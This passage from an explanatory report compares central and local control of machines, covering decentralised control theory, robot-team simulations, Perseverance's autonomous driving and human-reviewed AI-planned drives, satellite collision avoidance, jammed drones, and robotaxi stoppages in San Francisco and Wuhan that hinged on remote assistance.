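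The early controller's move both changes the number and signals its new value to the late controller. Zhu and Başar (2026) point out in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* that, with more than two controllers, every action except the last has this double role. This double role can make local behaviour hard for an outsider to judge. An inspector who saw the early controller use effort to push the number from 1 to 5, away from the target, might well report a fault.

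Rounding to several values can beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor, according to work reviewed in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010). The best rule is much harder to find. The preprint *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) reports a critical value of k for each spread of x₀. At or above that value, movement is penalised heavily enough that linear rules are best. Below it, every best rule for the early controller is nonlinear and cannot be written as a finite formula built from arithmetic, roots, exponentials and logarithms. If the proof holds, the two-value rule improves on linear rules but is not the best.

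If the controllers can communicate over an instant and perfect channel, the difficulty disappears and linear rules are best again. But Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, argue that the core difficulty remains when the channel is imperfect, and that for any fixed level of channel noise, nonlinear rules can still outperform linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor. Two local controllers connected by a poor radio link therefore can't be treated as one central controller.

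Planning over many steps is harder still. Computer scientists model it as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, which specifies the agents, the possible states of the world, each agent's possible actions and observations, the probabilities that link them, and a shared reward. Each agent must act only on its own observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best joint plan for a fixed number of steps is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. The worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time, an exponential of an exponential. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that two agents are enough for this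 result.

The number of possible plans grows rapidly with the number of steps. Suppose each of two units has two possible actions and receives one of two possible observations after each step. A complete plan specifies an action for every history of observations. Over three steps, a unit has seven histories and therefore 2⁷ = 128 possible plans, so there are 16,384 possible pairs of plans for the two units. Over five steps, each unit has 31 histories and about two billion plans. Over ten steps, the number of plans for one unit has 308 digits.

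A single controller can condense its long history of observations into one set of probabilities about the present state and plan from those. When two units observe separately, each must also allow for what the other may have seen and will therefore do.

The proof concerns finding the exact best plan in the worst case. Designers usually accept a plan that is good enough, and many fleets have a structure that simplifies the problem, such as robots that work in separate rooms. A central office can also compute the local rules before the units set out. The designers then have to solve the hard problem, instead of a van in traffic, but they may have no way of telling how far their rules are from the best ones.

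### Robot teams in simulation

Experiments with robots can show how much poor coordination reduces a team's performance. Jamshidpey, Wahby and colleagues (2024), in *Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs*, compared five ways of getting ground robots to visit every part of a simulated arena, four metres square and scattered with obstacles. In the most local design, robots drove in straight lines and turned at random when they met a wall. In another, hovering drones acted as beacons and sent robots away from crowded areas. In a hybrid design, three drones led a line of robots using a self-organising hierarchy. In a centralised formation, one drone with a view of the whole arena led the line. In the most central design, one drone guided the robots along paths planned in advance.

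The researchers ran 2,000 trials, 50 for each design in each setting. The table gives the average share of the arena the robots covered and the number of simulation steps they took in the trials with 100 obstacles.

| Design | Eight robots | Eight robots, four of which fail | Sixteen robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 93.5% in 7,624 | 82.0% in 9,275 | 97.7% in 5,355 |
| Beacons | 92.4% in 7,612 | 80.5% in 8,901 | 98.1% in 5,482 |
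| Hybrid formation | 100% in 4,101 | 61.7% in 4,101 | 100% in 1,702 |
| Centralised formation | 100% in 4,101 | 61.7% in 4,101 | 100% in 1,702 |
| Planned paths | 100% in 3,392 | 58.6% in 3,360 | 100% in 1,778 |

Without failures, the more central designs covered everything in about half the time. They also made better use of extra robots than the researchers had expected. As the team grew from four robots to sixteen, the centralised formation covered the arena more evenly, while the random walkers covered it less evenly because they kept crossing ground others had visited. Jamshidpey and colleagues note that the arena stayed the same size, so the extra robots crowded it and may have put the local designs at a disadvantage.

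When four of the eight robots failed, the local designs eventually covered more of the arena, but they took more than twice as long. After equal running times, the more central designs generally did as well or better. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the more central designs, because the drones did not change their routes to cover the strips that the failed robots had left.

The trials did not test what happens when a supervising drone fails or when communications are delayed or overloaded. In terms of the break-even example, the study measured the harm from poor coordination when there was almost no delay to weigh against it. Only the random walkers, which had no drone, could have carried on unaffected if the drones had failed.

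The choice of architecture mattered much less in *Should we get involved?* (Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner, 2025), which simulated robots dismantling a nuclear site. Under central control, a planner had access to every robot's condition and assigned each task to the robot least likely to fail. Under the decentralised design, the planner auctioned each task, and the robots bid with their own estimates of the chance of failure. Teams had four, six, eight or ten robots. A human operator stayed out, helped with a task, or took a robot away for other work. The study ran each combination 40 times, for a total of 960 runs.

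Architecture had no significant overall effect on completion time (p = 0.796). Help from the operator shortened a run by about 21 seconds on average, and taking a robot away lengthened it by about 43. The architectures differed mainly in teams of four. Without a human, the auction took 252 seconds on average and the central planner took 274. When the operator took a robot away, the planner was faster, at 316 seconds compared with 343 for the auction. Bolarinwa and colleagues suggest that the central planner's fuller information may explain the differences in small teams, but fuller information cannot explain why the auction was faster without a human.

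The similar results are not very surprising, because the two designs shared most of their parts. Both chose robots using the same kind of estimate, and the auction still needed a central planner to run it. If the planner had lost contact, neither design could have assigned new tasks. The researchers did not simulate communication failures, so the study compares two ways of collecting information over a working network.

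*Distributed and Centralized Task Allocation*, by van der Horst and Noble, describes a simulation modelled on groups of small satellites that accounts for communication overhead. The network had 225 nodes in a square grid, each able to communicate only with its immediate neighbours. Forty tasks arrived over 2,000 time steps, and each consisted of five jobs for different kinds of specialist. Under central control, a manager regularly polled the nodes to keep its map of the network up to date. Under local control, a node with a job to pass on held an auction among the nodes within a few hops.

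This is the only one of the three simulations in which communication links broke. A failed node took its connections with it, so messages had to be rerouted and the manager's map went out of date. In one worked case, to complete 39 of the 40 tasks at a moderate failure rate, the manager had to poll at least every 50 steps, and the system used about 1,500 units of energy, compared with about 610 for the auctions. When no nodes failed, central control completed every task, while auctions with too short a range missed some.

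The central manager did better in small networks because its polling overhead grows with the square of the number of nodes. Van der Horst and Noble used formulas for the maximum overhead to estimate a break-even point of 16 nodes. That estimate is probably too low because the formulas overstate the manager's overhead far more than that of the auctions. For the full grid, they give roughly 26,000 units for central control and 1,600 for the auctions. The model also left out the loss of individual messages between working nodes, which happens on noisy radio links.

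Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), of the German Aerospace Center, make the strongest recent argument for central command in missions where people must be able to step in. In *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, they review published work on swarms of drones and other uncrewed vehicles and argue that a central command node makes a swarm more predictable, gives investigators a clear decision-maker to hold responsible, and gives human commanders one place to intervene. They state in the abstract that centralised designs with spare command nodes and many communication paths outperform the alternatives "across all metrics".

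The review's own ratings do not support that claim. It rates centralised designs high on efficiency, predictability, human integration and adaptability. Even with the spare nodes and extra paths, they get only a medium rating on fault tolerance and communication robustness, where decentralised designs rate high. These ratings are qualitative judgements from the literature, so the review discusses communication failure but does not test it. It also proposes, as a safeguard, letting individual vehicles decide for themselves within broad orders, which makes the recommended architecture partly a hybrid.

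## How are machines supervised where nobody can intervene in time?

A rover on Mars, a satellite on a collision course and a drone under radio jamming may all have to act before a supervisor can answer. People still set their goals and limits in advance. If those instructions don't fit the situation, a rover can usually stop and wait for help, but the satellite can't stop and the drone may have only seconds to act.

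### The daily cycle on Mars

Mars is on average 225 million km from Earth, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the Perseverance rover for NASA (*NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). A radio signal takes 12.5 minutes to cover that distance, so a question and its answer take at least 25 minutes. In practice the delay is closer to a day, because the rover reports at scheduled times and people need a working shift to plan the next drive.

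*Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto et al., 2023) describes this cycle during a month of fast driving in 2022. After a drive, the rover sends back images, its estimated position and any fault reports. An analyst checks whether a fault stopped the drive, all the wheels are on the ground and any hazards are nearby, then gives a "Go" or "No-Go" for more driving. Planners draw the next route on a map, software turns the drawing into commands, and other software checks them before the team transmits the plan. The team planned five days a week, so a Friday plan typically covered three sols (Martian days).

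The rover's planners usually direct the first stretch of a drive, up to about 30 metres, using a 3D model built from the latest images. Beyond that, they set waypoints at most about 120 metres apart and mark keep-out zones that the rover must not enter. The onboard driving software, AutoNav, chooses the route between waypoints. According to NASA, AutoNav detects large rocks and steep slopes well but does not detect sand, so planners have to mark sandy areas by hand.

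### How Perseverance chooses a path

*Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) and *MLNav* (2022) describe the path planner inside AutoNav. It works in a repeating cycle:

1. The rover takes pairs of images and uses the differences between them to build a height map of the ground.
2. The planner generates a set of candidate paths and sorts them by how well they lead towards the goal.
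3. Starting at the top of the list, it checks each path for collisions until it reaches a cut-off, because checking them all would take too long.
4. It chooses the best of the paths it has checked, and the rover drives on.
5. If it finds no safe path, the rover stops and waits for instructions.

The collision check takes most of the computing time. An exact check would calculate how all the wheels and the jointed suspension settle on uneven ground, which is too slow for a spacecraft computer. Otsu and Ghosh (2018), in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, replaced that calculation with bounds on the clearance under the body, the tilt and the suspension angles. The bounds are guaranteed to be conservative, so a path that passes in the worst case should be safe. This constraint is verifiable, but it makes the planner reject some safe paths,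 and it holds only if the height map is right and the ground is firm.

The rover also has to know where it is to avoid the keep-out zones. It uses visual odometry, which compares successive images to measure how far it has moved and how much its wheels have slipped. Small errors add up over a drive, so AutoNav allows for them by keeping further from the zones.

### How much of the driving is autonomous?

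*Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reported that AutoNav evaluated 88% of the 17.7 km that the rover covered in its first Martian year. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 11 December 2025 the team had commanded over 42.3 km of driving, more than 90% of which it counted as autonomous.

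That 90% overstates how often the rover chose its own path. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) shows that the total includes drives in which the rover mapped the ground but followed the path sent from Earth without using the map. These drives made up about 15% of the distance up to September 2024. The mode in which the rover steers around hazards by itself accounted for 75% of the distance, both up to that date and in the newer figures.

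People also influence how much of the driving AutoNav does by choosing the route. For the 2022 campaign, planners could send the rover 2.4 km through a field of sand ripples and rocky outcrops or 4.8 km around it. They chose the longer route because they expected AutoNav to drive 200 to 250 metres per sol there, compared with less than 50 on many sols in the rough ground. The rover then drove 5,063 metres in 31 sols, 94.8% of it with AutoNav. Its predecessors had used AutoNav for less than 7% of their driving. On the last three sols, the rover covered 700 metres under plans written by planners who did not know where the previous sol's drive had ended.

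### When the rover stopped

On sol 385 the rover drove only 14 metres. Its route ran between two crater rims, with a keep-out zone on each side. After almost 470 metres of driving under the same plan, its position estimate was too uncertain to guarantee that it would stay out of the zones, so it stopped. The planners had expected this, and they used new images to correct the estimate and send the rover through.

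A longer failure came in 2024, when AutoNav could not be used for two months because the ground was too steep or too rocky for its settings. Planners had to guide the rover by hand. Engineers had originally limited AutoNav to slopes of 16 degrees, based on how a test rover performed in pure sand dunes. Maimone and colleagues report that a special team later changed the limits and the software, using simulations to check that a higher tilt limit would not harm overall performance. The rover could not drive itself on this ground because AutoNav's limits were too strict, and only people on Earth could change them.

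Sometimes the supervisors also suspend a check. On one 75-metre stretch, the ground was so featureless that visual odometry failed 34 times, 42% of all its failures in the mission. For the third drive there, planners switched off the usual response to such failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. The rover could not have made this decision alone, but the decision was well supported. According to the design specifications, the rover could still free itself after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress, and the ground had proved firm.

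Neither the planners nor AutoNav can detect every hazard. Verma and colleagues report that the steering motors stalled against rocks that were mostly buried. On another slope that had looked simple to the team, the soil gave so little grip that many drives ended in faults.

In February 2026 the Perseverance rover gained a way to correct its own position estimate. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026), the rover compares a panorama with a stored orbital map and finds its location to within about 25 centimetres in two minutes. Previously, the error could reach 35 metres on a long drive, and a correction from Earth could take a day or more. In tests on data from 264 earlier stops, the method found the right location every time.

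The program runs on a fast commercial processor that was not built to withstand radiation, so the rover runs it more than once and one of the main computers checks that the answers match. In the first operational use, one attempt failed on a memory error and the next two agreed. This protects against random memory faults, but if the map is wrong, every run could give the same wrong answer. JPL says the rover can now drive "potentially unlimited distances without calling home". But planners still have to mark sand along the way, which is a serious limit. Spirit, an earlier rover, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

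### Who checked the AI-planned drives?

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, following waypoints chosen by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Claude analysed images and slope data from orbit, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route. According to JPL's announcement, this happened "without the input of human route planners".

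Claude planned only the first draft of the route. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Images taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed sand ripples more clearly at one narrow corridor, and the rover's drivers divided the route there more finely than Claude had. Before sending the commands, the engineers also ran them through a simulated copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. JPL's animation shows that the rover was still comparing possible paths for itself during the second drive.

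JPL therefore verified the plans using people and its own simulator, and the AI model had no authority to send them. The demonstration moved part of the central planning from people to software but did not change the division of authority between Earth and the rover. Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate the method will halve planning time, but two drives are too few to establish that or to show how often the model would miss a serious hazard. Both accounts also come from organisations with an interest in the result.

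### Choosing targets and going into safe mode

Perseverance can also choose some of its scientific targets. After a drive, software called AEGIS looks for rocks in the images, ranks them by features that scientists have specified, and points an instrument at the best one. The scientists see the choice when the data arrive. A poor choice wastes a measurement but does not endanger the rover, so it needs no approval beforehand. JPL (2025) describes another program that rearranges the day's schedule if an activity fails or ends early or late.

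Spacecraft have a safe mode for faults that their software cannot handle. The craft stops all non-essential work, keeps itself powered and at a tolerable temperature, and listens for commands. On sol 390, an unknown software bug reset Perseverance's computer mid-drive and put the rover into safe mode. The reset also prevented the rover from saving some information about its own state, which engineers had to restore before it could move. The rover did not drive for the next four sols. Engineers on Earth have had to resolve faults in onboard decision-making software before, including one in NASA's Remote Agent in 1999.

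Safe mode works only when a craft can safely suspend its work. Landing on Mars takes about seven minutes, less time than a signal takes on average to reach Earth, and a craft that entered safe mode halfway down would crash. Engineers therefore have to test the landing software before launch and give it full control until the craft touches down.

### Satellites that have to avoid one another

Radio signals reach satellites in low orbit within milliseconds, but gaps between contacts and the number of warnings limit what supervisors can do. If an operator has 5,000 satellites and each has to avoid something twice a month, that makes 10,000 manoeuvres a month, or about one every four minutes, day and night. A control room could fall behind, much like the robotaxi operators with a growing queue.

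Onboard collision avoidance, which SpaceX uses for its Starlink satellites, relies on shared data. Radars and telescopes track satellites and debris, while operators supply the paths they expect their own satellites to follow. A tracking service compares these paths and issues a warning for each predicted close approach, with the time, the expected distance and the uncertainty. The operator sends the warnings to the satellite, whose software calculates the probability of a collision and plans a small engine burn if it exceeds a set threshold. The satellite then reports its new path so the service can check it against all the others.

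The centre sets the threshold and supplies the data, and the satellite decides when and how to move. In a simple model, where the position error has the same spread σ in each direction across the line of approach, the collision probability is approximately

P ≈ (r²/2σ²)·exp(−d²/2σ²)

Here d is the expected distance at closest approach and r is the combined radius of the two objects, which must be small compared with σ. With d = 500 metres, r = 10 metres and a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a σ of 200 metres gives a probability of about 0.5 in 10,000, and the satellite stays on course. If σ is 300 metres, the probability is 1.4 in 10,000 and the satellite moves. If σ is 1,000 metres, the probability falls back to 0.4 in 10,000 because the possible positions are spread over a much larger area, so very poor tracking can make a close approach look acceptable.

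A second problem arises when both objects can manoeuvre. Suppose two satellites are due to pass too close. If both operators raise their satellites' orbits by the same amount, the distance between them hardly changes, and if each operator expects the other to move, neither does. Marschak and Radner's team theory covers coordination failures like these, but it assumes a shared goal, which rival operators may not have.

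People as well as software cause such failures. In September 2019 the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite out of the way of a Starlink satellite. SpaceX said a fault in its paging system had kept its operator from seeing later messages about the increased risk. Publishing planned manoeuvres early and agreeing in advance who gives way would help, whether people or programs make the decisions. These measures work only if each satellite follows its announced path, because an onboard program that keeps changing its plan to suit its own satellite makes everyone else's predictions out of date.

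### Drones that lose their radio link

A jammer transmits noise on a drone's frequencies so that the drone cannot pick out its operator's commands or the operator cannot see its video. An attack drone is likely to lose its link near the target, where it flies low behind trees or buildings and may be close to an enemy jammer. Jamming can also block satellite navigation. The control software then has to rely on the drone's onboard equipment.

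Motion sensors can keep a drone on course for a short time. They measure acceleration, and the software adds up the measurements to estimate position. A constant acceleration error b produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. With an error of 0.05 metres per second squared, the drone is 2.5 metres off after ten seconds and 90 metres off after a minute. A camera can reduce this drift by tracking features on the ground or comparing them with a stored map, much as Perseverance does to find its position. Smoke, darkness or snow can make the images useless.

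Some drones use target tracking for the last part of an attack. The operator marks an object on the video while the link still works, and the software then follows that object in the camera image and steers towards it. At 100 km/h, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds. Once the link is lost, the operator cannot call off the attack, even if a civilian vehicle pulls up beside the target. Software that searches for a target itself takes over a much larger decision, which the rules on autonomous weapons treat as a separate matter. Some forces avoid the problem by controlling drones through a long optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect. The operator keeps control to the end, but the fibre adds weight and can snag or break.

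Both sides in Ukraine use jamming heavily, and the war has created a market for guidance modules of this kind. A manufacturer's hit rate for these modules depends on what the company counts. Suppose an army launches 100 drones, 50 get close enough to lock on to a target, and 40 hit it. The hit rate is 80% of the drones that locked on, but only 40% of those launched. If experienced crews receive the new modules first, some of the difference from ordinary drones will be due to the crews. A fair field test would count every launch, with and without the module, under similar jamming and against similar targets. It would also count strikes on wrong targets, which is hard when the drone destroys itself and its last images never reach the operator. Someone else then has to observe the strike, perhaps with a second drone.

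### Why success on Mars does not carry over directly

The three settings differ most in what a delay or an error does to the machine and the people around it.

| Setting | Cost of waiting | Cost of a wrong action | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover between waypoints | Usually a day or a few days of driving | From a wasted day to the loss of the mission | Good while the rover has power, a radio link and a way out |
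| Satellite facing a close approach | None at first, but possibly a collision if the wait lasts too long | Wasted fuel, a new close approach or a collision | Good after an unnecessary manoeuvre, none after a collision |
| Attack drone under jamming | The target, and often the drone, within seconds | Possibly the deaths of people who were not the target | None after a strike |

A simple rule shows how strongly the rover's situation favours caution. Let w be the cost of waiting, L the loss from a disastrous action, and p the probability that acting now would cause a disaster that a review from Earth would have prevented. Waiting is better if

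p·L > w

Maimone and colleagues report that NASA has asked the team to plan for more than another decade of operations, or roughly 3,500 sols. If waiting loses one sol and a disaster loses all of them, the rover should stop whenever the probability of disaster, p, is above about 1 in 3,500. A satellite can apply the same rule only until shortly before closest approach. After that, waiting means losing the chance to act. Nobody can review a drone's actions in time during its final seconds, so the people who launch it must accept or reject the risk beforehand.

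The rover's surroundings also make its decisions easier to check. Rocks stay still while it plans, no other vehicle reacts to its movements, and nobody paints false obstacles on the ground or jams its radio to trigger a predictable response. On a city street or a battlefield, a path that is safe when the machine checks it may be blocked a second later, either by accident or deliberately.

Perseverance also gets far more human attention than most machines ever will. Its robotic operations team has had up to 60 engineers, who can spend a whole shift on one drive and months revising a limit. The control room in the delivery example had two people for forty vans.

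## What happened when robotaxi fleets depended on remote help?

A robotaxi gets far less human attention than a Mars rover. Waymo has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026). In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco caused many of Waymo's cars to send requests for help at once. In March 2026 about 100 of another company's robotaxis stopped on the same evening in Wuhan, China.

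### Advice at Waymo, steering at Tesla

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote operators. Interiano (2026) replied for the lorry company Aurora, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, that its remote staff can only advise and that a lorry that gets no answer makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo and Tesla replied separately about their own systems.

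When a Waymo car's software meets an ambiguous scene, it sends a request, which the company's system passes to a free agent certified for that type of request. The agent may check whether the cabin is clean or suggest a path round an obstacle, and is then free to take another request. The car makes its own driving decisions throughout and, according to Waymo's reply, resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. It can also reject or postpone the advice. In one video that Waymo cites, the car waits for a cyclist to pass before it takes the suggested route.

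All of this is remote assistance, and Waymo says it has never used remote driving. One of its tools comes close, letting a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, agents had used it only in training.

Tesla gives its operators more authority. They may change the car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it remotely. An operator can take over only if the car is travelling at 2 mph or less and its software grants access, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla allows this so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. But the operator steers using delayed video, and a car at 10 mph travels about 2.2 metres in half a second.

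| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Operators on duty | About 70 worldwide | Not disclosed |
| Locations | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto |
| One-way signal delay | Median of about 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from centres abroad | Not disclosed |
| Remote steering | None, apart from the 2 mph tool | Last resort, up to 10 mph |
| How often operators help | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

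Signals between Waymo's cars and its agents in the Philippines take about half a second round trip. That lag would clearly harm remote driving but matters much less for advice. Most of the total delay comes from finding a free agent and giving the agent time to look. Waymo put the average total at "a matter of seconds" but gave no worst case, although Markey had asked for one.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their operators help. Waymo's staffing gives only a loose upper limit on that rate. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, in which time the cars drive about four million miles, or 340 miles per agent-hour. If each request took 30 seconds, an agent who never paused could answer 120 an hour, or one every 2.8 miles. The real rate could be far lower. Waymo says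 that requests per mile have fallen as its software has improved, but it publishes no figures.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then takes its turn. The cars could do this on their own, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that they sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. The company had added these confirmations as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages. This time the requests spiked and a backlog formed, much as the queue model predicts when requests share a cause. Some cars blocked traffic while they waited.

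Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reconstructs the evening from the mayor's text messages. At 4 p.m. Waymo said its cars were still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Lurie told the company's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. At 8:24 p.m. the chief executive wrote to Lurie that her teams had cleared all the reported locations before 7 p.m. and were supposed to have told him.

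At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo said that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a summary of an investigation by *Fast Company* magazine, reports that emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times on the day of the surge and spent almost three hours on the line. A car's request for help and a dispatcher's report of the same car could therefore both be waiting for an answer.

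Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, while SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others held up firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

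The figure of 1,500 is almost certainly the number of stops, not cars. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, put the company's whole Bay Area fleet at more than 800 vehicles. That is too few for 1,500 different cars to have stalled, so many must have stopped more than once.

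These totals don't give a reliable failure rate. A car that waited three minutes and then crossed may appear in both figures, and some cars probably stopped because traffic ahead of them had jammed. If every stoppage had happened at a dark signal, and Waymo had left those signals out of its 7,000, about 19% of approaches would have ended in a stoppage (1,600 out of 8,600). A two-minute stoppage also counts the same as a forty-minute one, and at the hearing Waymo declined to disclose how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic.

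### Did the link fail or the people fall behind?

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports instead that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. It says most cars pulled over, and the 63 cases were cars that had stopped in intersections to wait for human commands. Waymo said at the hearing that the system was overwhelmed. Both explanations could be true in different parts of the city.

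The two failures need different remedies. In its reply to Markey, Waymo said that a car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. If that worked as described, cars that lost their connection would have pulled over. A car waiting for a response to its request is still connected, so this fallback would never start. That would explain why cars stood in intersections, though Waymo has not published the logs that could confirm it.

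In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates about two further possibilities. The cars may have rejected everything the agents suggested, or the software that sorts and assigns requests may have handled the overload badly and added to the delays caused by the shortage of agents. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Helping the second car in a line achieves nothing until someone moves the first, so the order in which agents free the cars matters, and handling each request separately would ignore that order.

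More agents would have shortened the queue, and even seventy is an optimistic figure for the capacity available, because the pool serves every Waymo city and includes the specialists who deal with collisions and the police. Agents may answer only the types of request they are certified for, so some could have been free while requests of another type waited. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited the programme in 2025. Waymo's summary of the audit covers training, daily operations and the line between advising and driving, but not capacity in an emergency.

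### The Wuhan stoppage

At about 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began to receive calls that cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, had stopped in the road. A traffic officer cited by Reuters (2026) said at least 100 cars were affected. According to The Next Web (2026), the cars did not pull over, and some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported that all the passengers got out safely. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) describes a crash that happened after the driver of an off-road vehicle came upon a robotaxi that had suddenly stopped, and reports that the authorities ruled both parties liable. The affected cars were running again by the next morning.

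Police gave the preliminary cause as a "system failure", while Apollo Go's customer service staff blamed network problems, according to EVMagz. One unofficial explanation is that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud computers and were programmed to stop in place if that happened. Another is that an engineer sent a stop instruction. On 29 April, *China suspends robotaxi permits after Baidu Apollo Go outage in Wuhan* (Alvarez, 2026) reported that the cause was still unconfirmed. By then, Baidu's service in Wuhan was suspended and China had stopped issuing new robotaxi permits.

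If the cars stopped because they lost their connection, they had no central control and a poor local fallback, since stopping in a middle lane is a bad minimal risk condition. Baidu could fix that by giving the cars enough authority to reach the roadside on their own. If an engineer stopped them, the central stop command worked, but it stopped every car at once, wherever it was. The remedy would then be to limit how many cars one instruction can reach, or to let each car choose where to stop when it receives the command. Either way, the stops had a common cause, since 100 independent faults on one evening would be very unlikely.

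### When the remote helper was wrong

Remote operators can respond promptly and still be wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey describes an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board into a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote operator.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office argues that the case casts doubt on that assurance. The case does show a gap in the safeguard. Onboard software can compare a suggested path with what its sensors detect and reject one that would hit something. It may have no similar check on an operator's answer about what a scene means, such as whether a bus is picking up children. If the lane beside the bus was clear, a check for obstacles would have allowed the manoeuvre. Markey's office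 also asks whether the operator lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images, but it has no evidence for either.

Tesla's robotaxis have also crashed while remote operators were driving them. In these cases the operator steers the car, so the low speed limit is an important protection. Markey asked each company to describe any crash that remote help had contributed to. Tesla did not address the question in its reply, and Waymo declined to answer, citing commercial confidentiality.

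Passengers' accounts make it harder to tell whether remote agents advise the cars or drive them. In May 2026 a journalist's Waymo got stuck three times in flash floods in Atlanta. She told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that an agent twice had to reverse the car out manually (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). Her account alone isn't enough to choose between two explanations. The agent may have suggested a path backwards and left the driving to the car, which would look the same to a passenger, or Waymo may have begun to use more direct control since its letter in February.

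### What the stoppages show about correlated failure

In San Francisco, each request for confirmation was reasonable on its own, but the trouble came when hundreds of cars with the same software met the same unusual scene and turned to the same pool of people. The Fourth of July fireworks in 2026 led to another mass stoppage, this time without a blackout, when dozens of Waymos became stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a park in the city. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* (2026).

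Robotaxi failures would still be correlated without remote agents, because the cars share software. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 after several had passed stopped school buses, and nearly 3,900 in June 2026 because the software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes how three Waymos later entered the same closed section of freeway near Burlingame. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from California's freeways in November. These reports point to errors in the cars' own software, which can make them all drive where they shouldn't, rather than stop together as they do when waiting in a shared queue for remote help.

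These cases cannot show which arrangement fails more often. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine gets into the news and the city's records, but one that takes its turn at a dark traffic signal goes unrecorded unless the company publishes it, and Waymo had good reason to publish its 7,000 crossings. Records of remote help have a similar bias, because nobody reports it when an agent notices a fire hose and keeps a car away from it. According to GSMinfo's summary, Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, estimates that Waymo stoppages take about 20 minutes on average to resolve. Waymo says its agents answer within seconds. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Cummings's estimate concerns cars that became a problem for the city, while Waymo's average covers all requests.

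A fair comparison would need a record, for every request, of what the car would have done unaided, what the agent answered and how long the answer took. Waymo's statement that cars resolve most requests before an answer arrives suggests that many of the confirmations were unnecessary. It doesn't show whether the other requests needed an answer, and these may include the few in which an agent prevented a crash.

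### Waymo's changes and the floods of November 2026

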